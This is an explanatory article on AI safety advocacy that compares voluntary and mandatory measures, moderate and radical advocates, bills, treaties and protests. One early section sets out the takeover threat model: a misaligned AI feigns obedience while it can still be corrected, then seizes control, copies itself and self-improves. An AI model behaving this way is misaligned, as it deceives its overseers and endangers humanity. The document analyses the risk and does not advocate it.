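# Voluntary or mandatory measures against AI risk, and the line between moderate and radical advocacy

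## What do advocates of AI safety disagree about?

AI safety advocacy is the effort to persuade companies, governments and the public to reduce the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe. Advocates include research nonprofits, campaign groups, some politicians and many employees of AI companies. Most of them fear that AI could kill humanity or permanently disempower it, but they disagree about what to do. Some ask companies to adopt safeguards voluntarily. Others want laws with penalties, or a worldwide ban on the most advanced AI. They also disagree about whether tactics such as hunger strikes, blocking doorways and making very drastic proposals help the cause or make all advocates look irrational.

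### Why some researchers expect a catastrophe

In the most common version of the fear, a company builds an AI system that is very good at getting things done and can pursue goals for long stretches without supervision. Its goals differ slightly from the ones its operators intended, because training shapes a system's behaviour without letting anyone write the goals in directly. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computers and nobody able to switch the system off (researchers call this instrumental convergence). So a capable enough system, even one with no hatred of people, would have reason to look obedient while people could still modify it and to seize control once they couldn't.

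*Big Picture AI Safety* reports on interviews with 17 safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. This takeover story came up more often than any other. Seven experts accepted it to some degree and two explicitly disagreed. The sample is small, and everyone in it already took the danger at least somewhat seriously. One interviewee, Adam Gleave, answered the objection that a program confined to a computer can't take over anything. He said the world is vulnerable enough that a system only as able as himself would be a serious risk if it could copy itself and run cheaply. Other interviewees expected no coup and worried about people gradually losing influence, extreme inequality, or institutions collapsing.

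The worry is greater for superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. AI could reach that level through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train better versions of themselves. Four of the interviewees thought progress would likely become extremely fast once AI could do AI research, and one thought this unlikely.

Anthropic, one of the companies building advanced AI, warned in the paperwork for its stock market launch that such systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Pho reported in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (2026).

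### The main participants

- The frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, at present chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).
- Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their users; its chief executive, Buck Shlegeris, calls people who seek relatively cheap, incremental measures moderates and people who seek costly, far-reaching ones radicals.
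- METR is a nonprofit that tests what frontier models can do on their own and how dangerous that might be.
- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is one of the oldest organisations in the field, and its researchers have worked out a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence.
- The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit concerned with global catastrophic risks, best known for its open letters on AI.
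- PauseAI is a campaign group that started in 2023 and, PauseAI reports, has an organised presence in more than 15 countries.
- PauseAI US is its American sister group; in a fundraising document PauseAI US (2024) called a pause in frontier development "the only sensible response" to the danger.
- Stop AI is a protest group whose members are willing to be arrested, typically for blocking the doors of AI companies.

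Advocates of AI safety have criticised one another for years, often from opposite directions. Asked about the movement's mistakes in interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety*, some experts said that colleagues put people off with weird or extreme views, or had campaigned for an unhelpful pause. Others said the movement had fed a race between the leading AI companies by supporting them, or had neglected government policy for too long. Williams (2026) repeats the complaint about closeness to companies in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, directing it at effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and that supplied much of AI safety's early money and staff.

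### What advocates demand

People in these disputes often confuse what an advocate wants with what the advocate will do to get it. Someone can want the whole industry shut down while writing polite letters to a senator, so it helps to rate demands and methods on separate scales.

The most moderate demands are for voluntary measures by companies. A voluntary commitment is a public promise about safety that no law obliges a company to make or keep. Several developers have put theirs into a frontier safety policy, a document that sets out which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal for international limits on AI, lists Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as examples. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside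 evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", which includes offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said his company would follow.

Laws on transparency and audits are the mildest form of mandatory regulation, meaning duties set by law with a public authority that can penalise a breach. A company may still build what it likes, but it has to disclose the risks and let outsiders check. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for such legislation, and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through them all: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit and the pacing go beyond transparency, since they restrict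 how fast a company may improve its models. The same safeguard can be either voluntary or mandatory. For example, Anthropic voluntarily promised embedded evaluators in September, and by November Amodei wanted the law to require them of everybody.

Further up are licensing and limits on computing power. Under licensing, a developer needs permission before it trains or releases a powerful model. Limits on computing power use the amount of calculation that goes into training as the trigger, because it is much easier to measure than danger. PauseAI (2024) would allow training above its threshold only where developers can guarantee safety, and a model crosses the threshold if it meets any one of these conditions:

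- more than $10^{12}$ parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model);
- more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) in training;
- capabilities that its developers expect to exceed those of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023.

The condition about GPT-4 would now cover every frontier model on the market. The industry has moved far past a threshold that was just ahead of it in 2023, so complying with the same wording would now require much more.

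A national moratorium halts specified AI development within one country; people usually call a temporary one a pause. The strongest measure is a worldwide ban enforced by states. PauseAI wants every member of the United Nations to sign a treaty and an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency to approve large training runs. Chip tracking, data centre inspections and rewards for whistleblowers would be used to detect violations. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* argues that pausing means giving up money and power, so no company or country will do it alone. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) presented a treaty based on work at MIRI, under which an international body would monitor AI development, ban large-scale training and restrict some research. He concedes that verification is hard, partly because dangerous AI work can look like harmless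 work. Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a milder, conditional treaty, under which a pause would begin only if AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable.

The scale combines how much a measure restricts with who, if anyone, compels it, but the two can vary separately. Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked companies to voluntarily stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't agree quickly. Even the voluntary pause would have restricted a developer far more than a reporting law. International agreements vary just as much in strictness. ABC News reports that the agreement Amodei considers most feasible would ban only narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, which would be less restrictive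 than many national laws.

### How they press for it

The most moderate form of advocacy is private persuasion. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, written for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests telling friends and colleagues candidly about one's worries and posting about them. Wiblin also suggests writing to, calling and visiting elected representatives, which is already lobbying. Organised groups lobby more. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes an open letter that 63 British politicians signed.

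Some advocates of AI safety hold lawful protests. PauseAI once described a London march of 300 people as the largest AI safety protest to date. Its rally on 21 November 2026 drew about 1,000, according to Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*.

Hunger strikes are hard to classify as moderate or radical, because they break no law but put a life at risk. Pho's *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 Elliot Callender, aged 22, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. Callender named eight conditions and said he would end the strike if any one of them was met. According to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026), Anthropic could meet at least one on its own. A protester can therefore use an extreme method to demand something that one company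 could do voluntarily.

Civil disobedience is deliberate, open and nonviolent lawbreaking as protest. On 19 November 2026 San Francisco police arrested four people for blocking the front doors of the same building, among them Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI. A police lieutenant told Pho that officers would give the four a ticket and a court date, then release them. Threats and violence, such as the April 2026 attack on Altman's home, differ from civil disobedience in kind as well as degree, because people who block a door do it openly, hurt nobody and wait for the police.

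Government force belongs on the scale of demands. Any binding law ultimately rests on lawful force, meaning state coercion under published rules that people can know and avoid breaking. An advocate who asks for such a law is using speech to ask the state to coerce. Advocates of a modest audit law with fines do this, and so did MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky in a 2023 TIME article calling for states to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike if necessary. Even Wiblin, who recommends very mild activism to readers, mentions American sabotage of Chinese AI projects as a last resort.

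### A ban by ordinary legislation

A bill in the US Congress is the clearest recent case of a far-reaching demand pursued by strictly lawful means. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, proposed it on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The ban would also cover systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Penalties could reach 20 years in prison, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow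 it down''* (2026).

This is among the most far-reaching demands, and the bill would also have the new department seek international bans. The means, however, are very conventional: two elected legislators, a press call and some supporting statements. Several of those statements came from current employees of AI companies. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity".

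The bill has little chance of passing a Republican-controlled Congress, and it divided people who share its sponsors' worry. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but did not endorse the ban, and called for "a more measured approach". He disagreed with their demand but did not object to how they were pursuing it.

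### Timeline, March 2023 to December 2026

- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute issued its open letter, which went on to collect 31,810 signatures.
- 29 March 2023: TIME published Yudkowsky's article.
- 21 July 2023: Seven AI companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House.
- 25 October 2023: The Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice published a joint letter on AI licensing.
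- November 2023: Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies promised, at a summit in Seoul, to publish frontier safety policies.
- 29 September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on frontier developers.
- August 2025: Scher presented the treaty proposal based on MIRI's work.
- September 2025: The Future of Life Institute drew up a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, which has since gathered more than 134,000 signatures.
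- 29 September 2025: Newsom signed SB 53, a transparency law for frontier developers.
- April 2026: An attacker targeted Altman's home.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei, Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed a slower pace of development within nine hours, as Berkowitz recounted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).
- 23 September 2026: Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill.
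- 20 October 2026: Campaigners set this date for a walkout to "freeze AI", and Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists National Nurses United and Public Citizen among the partners.
- 19 November 2026: Anthropic's shares began trading while protesters gathered in San Francisco and New York, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026).
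- 23 November 2026: Callender began his hunger strike.
- 5 December 2026: Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest group, and Pull The Plug UK led hundreds of people through central London to demand controls on AI.

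## What makes an advocate moderate or radical?

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research defines moderates and radicals in *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, an August 2025 post on LessWrong, a web forum used by AI safety researchers. Shlegeris (2025) names PauseAI and MIRI as examples of radicals and calls himself a moderate. He spends most of his time on safeguards that AI companies could adopt on a small safety budget, and on persuading them to make that budget slightly bigger. Under this definition, an advocate's label depends on how much their demands would cost, not on how dangerous they think AI is or whether they are willing to break the law.

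Shlegeris wanted the definition so that he could argue that moderate work greatly helps the judgment of the people who do it. People had often told him that radicals see more clearly, because moderates work with company staff and become too friendly to the companies. He agrees that this happens, but thinks moderate work has this benefit too.

### Why an informed audience might help

A moderate in Shlegeris's position has to persuade company staff who know a lot about AI and what goes on inside their companies. If he bluffs, they notice and think less of him. If they find a flaw in his argument, he has to fix it or look for better evidence, and sometimes they teach him something. He makes specific requests, so he can see whether anyone acts on them, and he has little need to go viral or sound more confident than he is. A radical mostly addresses politicians and the public, who know less about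 AI and engage with it only briefly. Being dull can hurt a speaker more than being wrong with that audience. Shlegeris thinks the effect is "pretty big", and that people who work on radical policy often seem "disconnected from reality and sloppy with their thinking".

He doesn't consider the advantage a strong reason to think that moderates have the right overall strategy. He says it applies to people who, like him, work with AI companies from outside, and he believes that working inside one carries substantial risks for a person's judgment. He is enthusiastic about many radical projects and can imagine joining one. He attributes much of his difference from the radicals to specialisation, and most of the rest to disagreement about how dangerous AI is and which measures would help. He also concedes that he treated "moderate" as nearly the same thing as "works with AI companies", although someone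 could also be moderate by lobbying a government for very small regulations. He called his own categories "probably kind of dumb/misleading", and later regretted not spending longer on the post.

Shlegeris's evidence is mostly his own experience. When a reader asked whether talking to companies had achieved anything, he pointed to AI control, the kind of safety research that Redwood does. Several companies now work on it, and Google DeepMind's safety plan includes it. Another reader suspected that the companies would have done this anyway, since the basic idea is obvious. Shlegeris answered that working out the details had made a big difference to what companies planned, which is plausible but hard for an outsider to check.

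A PauseAI volunteer, who had given up a career in machine learning to join the group, disputed Shlegeris's claim that radicals don't care about details. The volunteer wrote that a recent campaign focused on specific testing commitments that Google DeepMind had broken, and that the campaigners considered how the company's staff would feel. But the volunteer also admitted to struggling to get two-way conversations with people at frontier developers. Shlegeris thinks moderates get their advantage from those conversations, so the reply supports him on that point.

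### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI replied that moderates are "selected to believe nice-sounding moderate things". He thinks people in a professional circle want to get along, so they settle on views that make nobody uncomfortable. In his view, anyone who follows the evidence to a stranger conclusion stops fitting in, and the others start calling that person an extremist. He doesn't think extremists are always right, and says some simply enjoy being extreme.

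He gave two examples from the circle around Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. Ajeya Cotra's report, usually known as Bio Anchors, forecast when AI would match human abilities, with a central estimate in the early 2050s. Joe Carlsmith's report estimated a 5% risk of catastrophe. Yudkowsky accused Carlsmith of the multiple-stage fallacy, in which a forecaster splits an event into many steps, gives each a modest probability and multiplies them. Six steps at 60% each give just under 5%, even if the event could also happen without some of the steps.

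Other commenters corrected his account of both reports:

- Bio Anchors came out in 2020, and Yudkowsky had dated it to 2021.
- He said Carlsmith gave only an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build AI agents. The 80% was for strong incentives to build a much more specific kind of system, one that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes and carries out plans, and understands what gaining power over people would involve.
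- Cotra's forecast had very wide error bars, with roughly a 25% chance of human-level AI by 2040. One defender of Yudkowsky read his public statements from 2021 as implying an even chance by 2040 or 2045, which is a smaller disagreement than his tone suggests.

Yudkowsky accepted the corrections about the date and the 80%. The commenter who corrected him on Carlsmith agreed that the report committed the fallacy and was wrong in an important way.

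In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) checks Cotra's forecast number by number. Cotra compared the computation needed to train a human-level system with the computation developers would be able to use. She expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the real figure was about 200%. Because of this and some smaller errors, she expected effective computing power (computation adjusted for how efficiently developers use it) to grow 3.6-fold a year, when it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, the gap compounds to a factor of about 230. These corrections don't settle whether a wish to sound reasonable caused the errors.

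Cotra based the 30% mainly on one paper, which found that the computation needed for a particular image-recognition task had halved every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She adjusted that figure downwards, partly because she expected faster progress on a narrow task than towards human-level AI. On a logarithmic scale, the adjustment accounts for a little under a third of the error in her estimate, and reliance on an unrepresentative task accounts for the rest. If social pressure affected the estimate, the adjustment is a likely place for it. But most of the error would have been there without the adjustment, and Cotra had said openly that she had spent less time on this number than on the other main ones. So the error seems to be due more to thin evidence than to a desire to please, though both may have contributed.

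Alexander gives Yudkowsky partial credit for being right in 2021 that the 2050s were too late an estimate. But Yudkowsky also expected a new approach to AI to make the whole calculation irrelevant, and that hadn't happened by early 2026. Progress mostly followed the measurable trends Cotra had relied on, but faster.

Shlegeris answered differently, saying that his argument doesn't apply to 2020 at all. Hardly anyone was asking AI companies for concrete changes to their safety practices then, so moderates in his sense barely existed. This is fair, but it also means the moderates he has in mind have only a short record to examine.

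Some readers defended Yudkowsky by saying that the reports contained bad reasoning as well as bad luck. One compared them to a published proof that mathematicians accept until somebody finds a counterexample. The mathematicians then find a mistake that a careful reader could have spotted earlier, and they should ask why nobody did. Another reader replied that almost anything looks obvious once the answer is known, so Yudkowsky deserves credit for the prediction but no extra credit for calling it obvious.

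Forecasting records are generally little help in deciding which side to trust on the larger danger. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) covers a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record at predicting world events) made predictions about threats to humanity. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Across four AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that took place, and the experts 24.6%. But across all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered subjects such as energy and nuclear weapons, forecasters' accuracy had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a global catastrophe was. A good record on questions about the next three years is therefore little reason to believe either a moderate or a radical about the rest of the century.

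### Easier questions and friendlier company

One reader pointed out that nearly all the advantages Shlegeris lists would apply even more strongly to a physicist. Physicists have expert audiences and get quick feedback, but this doesn't make physics a good way to prevent an AI catastrophe. The worry is that moderates work on the questions that are easiest to answer rather than the ones that matter most. It's much easier to find out whether a company could cheaply adopt some safeguard than how the world could stop building dangerous AI.

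A defender of Shlegeris first answered that the two groups work on much the same questions, then retracted about half of this. The defender still held that both groups need to know some of the same things, such as how fast AI will improve and how it could become dangerous. Moderates may well get better at understanding these things, but it doesn't follow that they get better at judging treaties.

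*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives some reason to think that hard questions reduce the advantage. It describes how 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI risk worked together to find out why. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Although both groups had informed opponents and a shared task, neither moved much towards the other. Shlegeris might reply that he usually argues about specific safeguards, where it's easier to show that somebody is wrong. That is probably true, but he would also be conceding a good deal to the streetlight objection.

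A demand for rigour can also keep people from addressing a large question. One commenter described a pattern in which someone argues that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and a technical expert finds a detail that isn't quite right. The first person thinks the detail doesn't affect the conclusion, so they don't spend years fixing it. The expert decides that the first person doesn't know the subject and goes back to narrower problems. Both have behaved reasonably by their own standards, but neither has considered whether the conclusion was true.

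One reader argued that the better people know company staff, the harder it is for them to believe that the staff are doing harm. The reader compared this to conservative judges on the US Supreme Court who drift left after decades in Washington, possibly because their friends there are liberals. Someone answered that moderates mostly deal with the companies' safety researchers, who generally aren't the ones doing harm. But moderates can pick up the staff's assumptions even if friendship doesn't bias them. Another commenter wrote that moderates test their ideas against reality "as interpreted by people at AI companies". Staff will quickly catch a technical error, but they're unlikely to object to a premise that everyone there shares, for example that the company has to keep training larger models.

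Moderates may also be less candid in public. A reader suggested that they have a relationship with the companies to protect, which comes close to accusing them of hiding their views. Shlegeris agreed that the constraint is real, and said it harms the wider community's understanding more than his own, because he can speak bluntly in private. If so, outsiders have less information than his contacts do.

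### Objections to the word "radical"

Several readers disliked the labels. One couldn't think of a time when they would be happy to be called a radical, and felt the word biased the debate. Another said it implies that the people it describes overestimate the danger, because if everyone agreed that AI was about to kill them, few people would call stopping it radical, however much political upheaval it took. Readers suggested "marginalists" and "reformers" instead, or "marginalists" and "revolutionaries".

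The second complaint is a good one. Whether a burdensome measure is excessive depends on what it prevents, which is what people disagree about. Evacuating a city would be excessive on an ordinary day but is sensible when a dam is about to burst. "Radical" is harmless as a description of how large a burden a measure would impose, but it is unfair when people hear it as a judgment that the burden isn't justified.

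### Moderate beliefs, strategies and attitudes

Shlegeris and Yudkowsky disagreed partly because they used "moderate" to describe different things. Shlegeris was praising moderate strategies, while Yudkowsky was mostly attacking moderate beliefs. A commenter who noticed this offered their own politics as an example. They held many opinions far outside the mainstream but voted for whichever ordinary party seemed less bad at the time.

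Shlegeris has a moderate strategy but not moderate beliefs. In the post he describes AI companies as "thoughtlessly lumbering towards the destruction of the world", partly out of greed and personal ambition. One reader hesitated to call his beliefs moderate because they include making deals with AI systems that don't share human goals. Some versions of these deals would offer the systems pieces of the observable universe.

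Graham (2019) divides people with moderate political beliefs into intentional moderates, who aim for the middle, and accidental moderates, who make up their own minds about each question and happen to come out near the middle on average. When public opinion shifts, an intentional moderate has to shift with it. Yudkowsky in effect accuses AI safety moderates of being intentional ones. An observer could test this when respectable opinion changes. Someone who changed their forecasts of human-level AI only after everyone else did would fit the charge better than someone who changed them early and gave reasons. The test is imperfect, because the same new evidence could change everyone's forecasts at once.

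An advocate's attitude to uncertainty is also separate from the size of their demands. A commenter imagined someone who donates to and marches with PauseAI, but who cares what informed supporters of Anthropic think and tries to state their case so well that they would mistake it for their own. This person makes a radical demand with a moderate's attitude, and might keep some of the benefits that Shlegeris describes. Conversely, people can ask for very small changes and be completely certain that nothing larger is necessary. Yudkowsky's example of an immoderate attitude was Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of doom at 99.9999%, although another reader objected that Yampolskiy might just be saying what he honestly believes.

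Advocates don't need a mass audience to make a large demand, either. The same commenter suggested that the way to pause the race might be to persuade Anthropic's leaders, or another well-informed group with power, that their strategy is mistaken. The idea has seemed less far-fetched since September 2026, when the heads of four frontier developers endorsed a slower pace, though public pressure may have influenced them as much as private argument did.

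### Tegmark's two camps

Two months after Shlegeris's post, Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, divided the community differently in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025). Camp A would race to superintelligence safely. Its members typically think market competition or China makes superintelligence inevitable, so their own company or country should build it first. Camp B thinks nobody should race, typically because its members think superintelligence would be uncontrollable or would lead to tyranny or extinction.

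He used two public statements to show the split. The heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In 2025 he invited the chief executives of every American frontier developer to sign his institute's call for a prohibition on superintelligence, and none did. He also thinks Camp A tends to favour self-regulation and voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding standards like those for medicines, which a company can't sell until independent experts approve them.

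That link between racing and voluntary measures has since weakened. Dario Amodei didn't sign and still runs a frontier developer, but in November 2026 he proposed rules that would bind every such company by law. An advocate can keep competing to develop frontier AI while asking the state to impose limits on all developers.

People also had different reasons for refusing to sign, but none of the three described here said that racing was a good idea. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, declined because he thought the statement was too vague to turn into law and that a prohibition might drive development into secret projects, where safety would be worse. Another reader agreed that nobody should build superintelligence until it's safe, but rejected the condition that the public must want it, noting that people had once opposed seat belts and the smallpox vaccine. An employee of a leading company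 told Tegmark that he would sign if he weren't afraid for his career.

Camp B is itself divided between people who would never build superintelligence and people who would wait until it's safe. One reader gave Stop AI and PauseAI as examples, and added that the difference hardly matters until there is a moratorium. Others described a group that belongs to neither camp, because its members want to stop the race and also to prepare in case they can't. The commenter TsviBT dismissed this group as fake, arguing that most people who claim to be in it really support racing. Several readers then said they did both kinds of work.

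*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply on the same forum, replaced the two camps with two plans. Plan 1 is to stop the race by international agreement and build superintelligence safely later. Plan 2 is to make things go as well as possible if the race continues. A person can support both, and the post argues that even people who put more hope in Plan 2 should often work on Plan 1, because it gets much less money. The two plans describe people who are unsure better than the two camps do. They work less well for anyone running a frontier developer, since a careful company that expects the race to continue has a reason to stay near the front, which speeds up the race.

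Some of Tegmark's critics accepted the distinction but objected to the question in his title. Raemon, a LessWrong regular, thought that asking people which side they are on would encourage them to defend a group instead of examining a belief. A reader who agreed cited climate change in the United States, where public doubt about the science had grown even as the evidence got stronger, because views on the subject had become a sign of party loyalty. Another reader replied that most countries never had this problem. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, a separate attempt to map the groups, Justen warns that opinions within each tribe vary too much to infer someone's beliefs from their group alone.

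### Eight advocates compared

Rating demands and means separately avoids some of these problems. In the table, means count as conventional if they are an ordinary part of politics or professional life.

| Advocate | Demand | Means |
|---|---|---|
| Buck Shlegeris, Redwood Research | Moderate: cheap safeguards inside AI companies | Conventional: research and conversations with company staff |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | In between: laws on audits, embedded evaluators and the speed of self-improvement | Conventional: essays and public statements, while running a frontier developer |
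| Max Tegmark, Future of Life Institute | Radical: no superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | Conventional: open letters |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI | Radical: a worldwide ban that states enforce | Conventional: books and articles |
| Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar | Radical: a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI | Conventional: a bill in Congress |
| PauseAI | Radical: a treaty to pause frontier development; in one campaign moderate, that Google DeepMind keep its promises | Mostly conventional: lobbying and lawful protest |
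| Stop AI | Radical: a permanent ban on superintelligence | Disruptive: blocking doors and accepting arrest |
| Elliot Callender | Mixed: any one of eight conditions, at least one of which Anthropic could meet alone | Extreme but lawful: a hunger strike |

Callender fits badly on a single scale from moderate to radical, although such a scale would work for Shlegeris at one end and Stop AI at the other. His smallest demand makes him more moderate than Sanders, but his means make him one of the most radical people in the table. Averaging the two would put him somewhere near Amodei, with whom he has almost nothing in common.

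Even two ratings don't capture Amodei very well. He asks for limits that would bind his own company while it trains the kind of model that PauseAI wants to pause. PauseAI's own position varies by campaign. When it asks Google DeepMind to honour a voluntary commitment, it demands less than Amodei does, though it uses a protest group's methods. The employee who told Tegmark that he was afraid to sign wants the same prohibition as Tegmark, but would look like a moderate to anyone judging by his actions.

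## Why do some advocates ask only for voluntary measures?

On 29 September 2026 six companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that President Trump called "morally binding". It provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but leaves the companies to police themselves. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei signed it and told journalists it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as complete and wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

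People can support the same voluntary promises for different reasons. Some think the state should not compel AI companies, or would do more harm than good by trying. Others would welcome a law but don't expect one soon, so they ask the companies, which might agree. Still others see a promise as an early version of what a law could later require.

Sacks comes closest to objecting to mandatory measures in principle, although praising one accord doesn't commit him to opposing every law. Buck Shlegeris works on what companies will accept now. In 2023, METR saw voluntary policies as a step towards regulation, and Amodei sees them that way today. Objections in principle seem to be rare among people who fear an AI catastrophe. The most thorough objections of this kind were written by people who weren't thinking about AI.

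### Objections to compulsion

The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard rejected all regulation of risky conduct. In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (1982), he argued that the law may act only against someone who invades another person's body or property, and that a vague risk of future harm doesn't count. Applied to AI, this would mean that a company training a dangerous model has not yet wronged anyone. Others may argue with it, refuse to work for it, or sue it after it has hurt them, but they may not forbid the training.

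Lawsuits offer no remedy after a catastrophe that kills everyone who could bring or judge them. The philosopher Robert Nozick shared many of Rothbard's premises but argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that people may prohibit some risky acts if they compensate those whom the prohibition puts at a disadvantage. Even a committed libertarian can therefore accept some compulsion if the risk is large enough.

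Matthew Barnett, who co-founded an AI startup and still considers himself an effective altruist, makes a more practical objection. He thinks societies usually regulate new technology too heavily, and he finds it hard to name one they regulate too little. He thinks governments would react strongly to AI even if safety advocates kept quiet, so further advocacy would probably make the rules even more excessive. Delay would also lead to more deaths if AI could cure diseases, or even ageing, for people alive now. Barnett is less worried about an AI takeover than most people in this dispute. He expects AI systems with their own goals to seek legal rights, find jobs and trade with humans.

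A reader replied that synthetic biology and gain-of-function research, in which scientists give viruses new abilities, are under-regulated, and thought AI was too. The reader saw a 3% chance that, within the year, someone would build an AI that could speed up AI research tenfold, and thought the danger of a foreign power stealing it was enough to justify strict security rules.

Barnett's historical pattern is some evidence, but it concerns how often governments err, and the size of the errors matters too. A legislature can repeal a rule that turns out to be too strict, but extinction can't be undone. Barnett could correctly answer that the deaths of people waiting for a cure can't be undone either, which is why his case depends so much on his low estimate of the danger.

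Another worry is that a government could use the power to license AI to pressure companies on other matters. In February 2026 the Trump administration declared Anthropic a threat to the national security supply chain and barred it from government contracts. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, the reason was that the company wouldn't allow its models to be used for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control. If the administration had also had the power to license models, it might have been able to shut the company down.

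In the June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei takes this danger seriously but still wants the government to be able to block a model's release. He would limit this power to four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three) and add protections against political favouritism. He worries that it isn't safe to entrust AI fully to either governments or companies.

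Leaving AI companies unregulated also concentrates power in those companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei was proposing how to slow down a race that his own company was winning, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. The argument from concentrated power is a good reason to limit a regulator's powers, but a weaker reason to have no regulator, unless one trusts a handful of executives more than an elected government restrained by courts.

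### What companies know, and what they will agree to

Companies also see a model's failures before legislators do, and they can change a test in a week. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. Amodei pairs this argument with the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people can't easily foresee a technology's effects until it's too late to manage them easily.

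Amodei thinks both points applied strongly to AI in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic expected that models might one day help someone make biological weapons, but it didn't know what form the danger would take or how to test for it. He writes that if requirements for future models are set out in a rigid list, items that barely matter are likely to take up 95% of the compliance work, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list. The 95% is plainly a figure of speech, but he says Anthropic has run into this problem several times with its own voluntary policy. The company could rewrite its list, whereas a legislature would have had to amend a statute.

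This is a strong argument against writing detailed rules early, and it comes from someone who has had to follow such rules. But it only holds for so long, because Congress can take several years to pass a law. If lawmakers wait until the danger is clear, the law will arrive well after the danger does. In June 2026, Amodei decided that they should wait no longer and asked for mandatory testing similar to aircraft certification. He still applies the old argument to dangers that haven't appeared yet, and doesn't want lawmakers to regulate those in advance.

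Voluntary measures may also spread by example, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". His November essay describes how this works in recruitment. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. This requires no law, and rivals copy a practice that another company has already tried.

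He admits that the method works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off, because he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate and because a company can set an example from second place. He also suspects that some candidates praise a practice mainly to look like a good fit for Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false idea of what recruits care about. The method probably does work for practices that are visible and fairly easy to adopt. It's much less likely to make a rival give up its best product, since few recruits would want to join a company that had fallen far behind.

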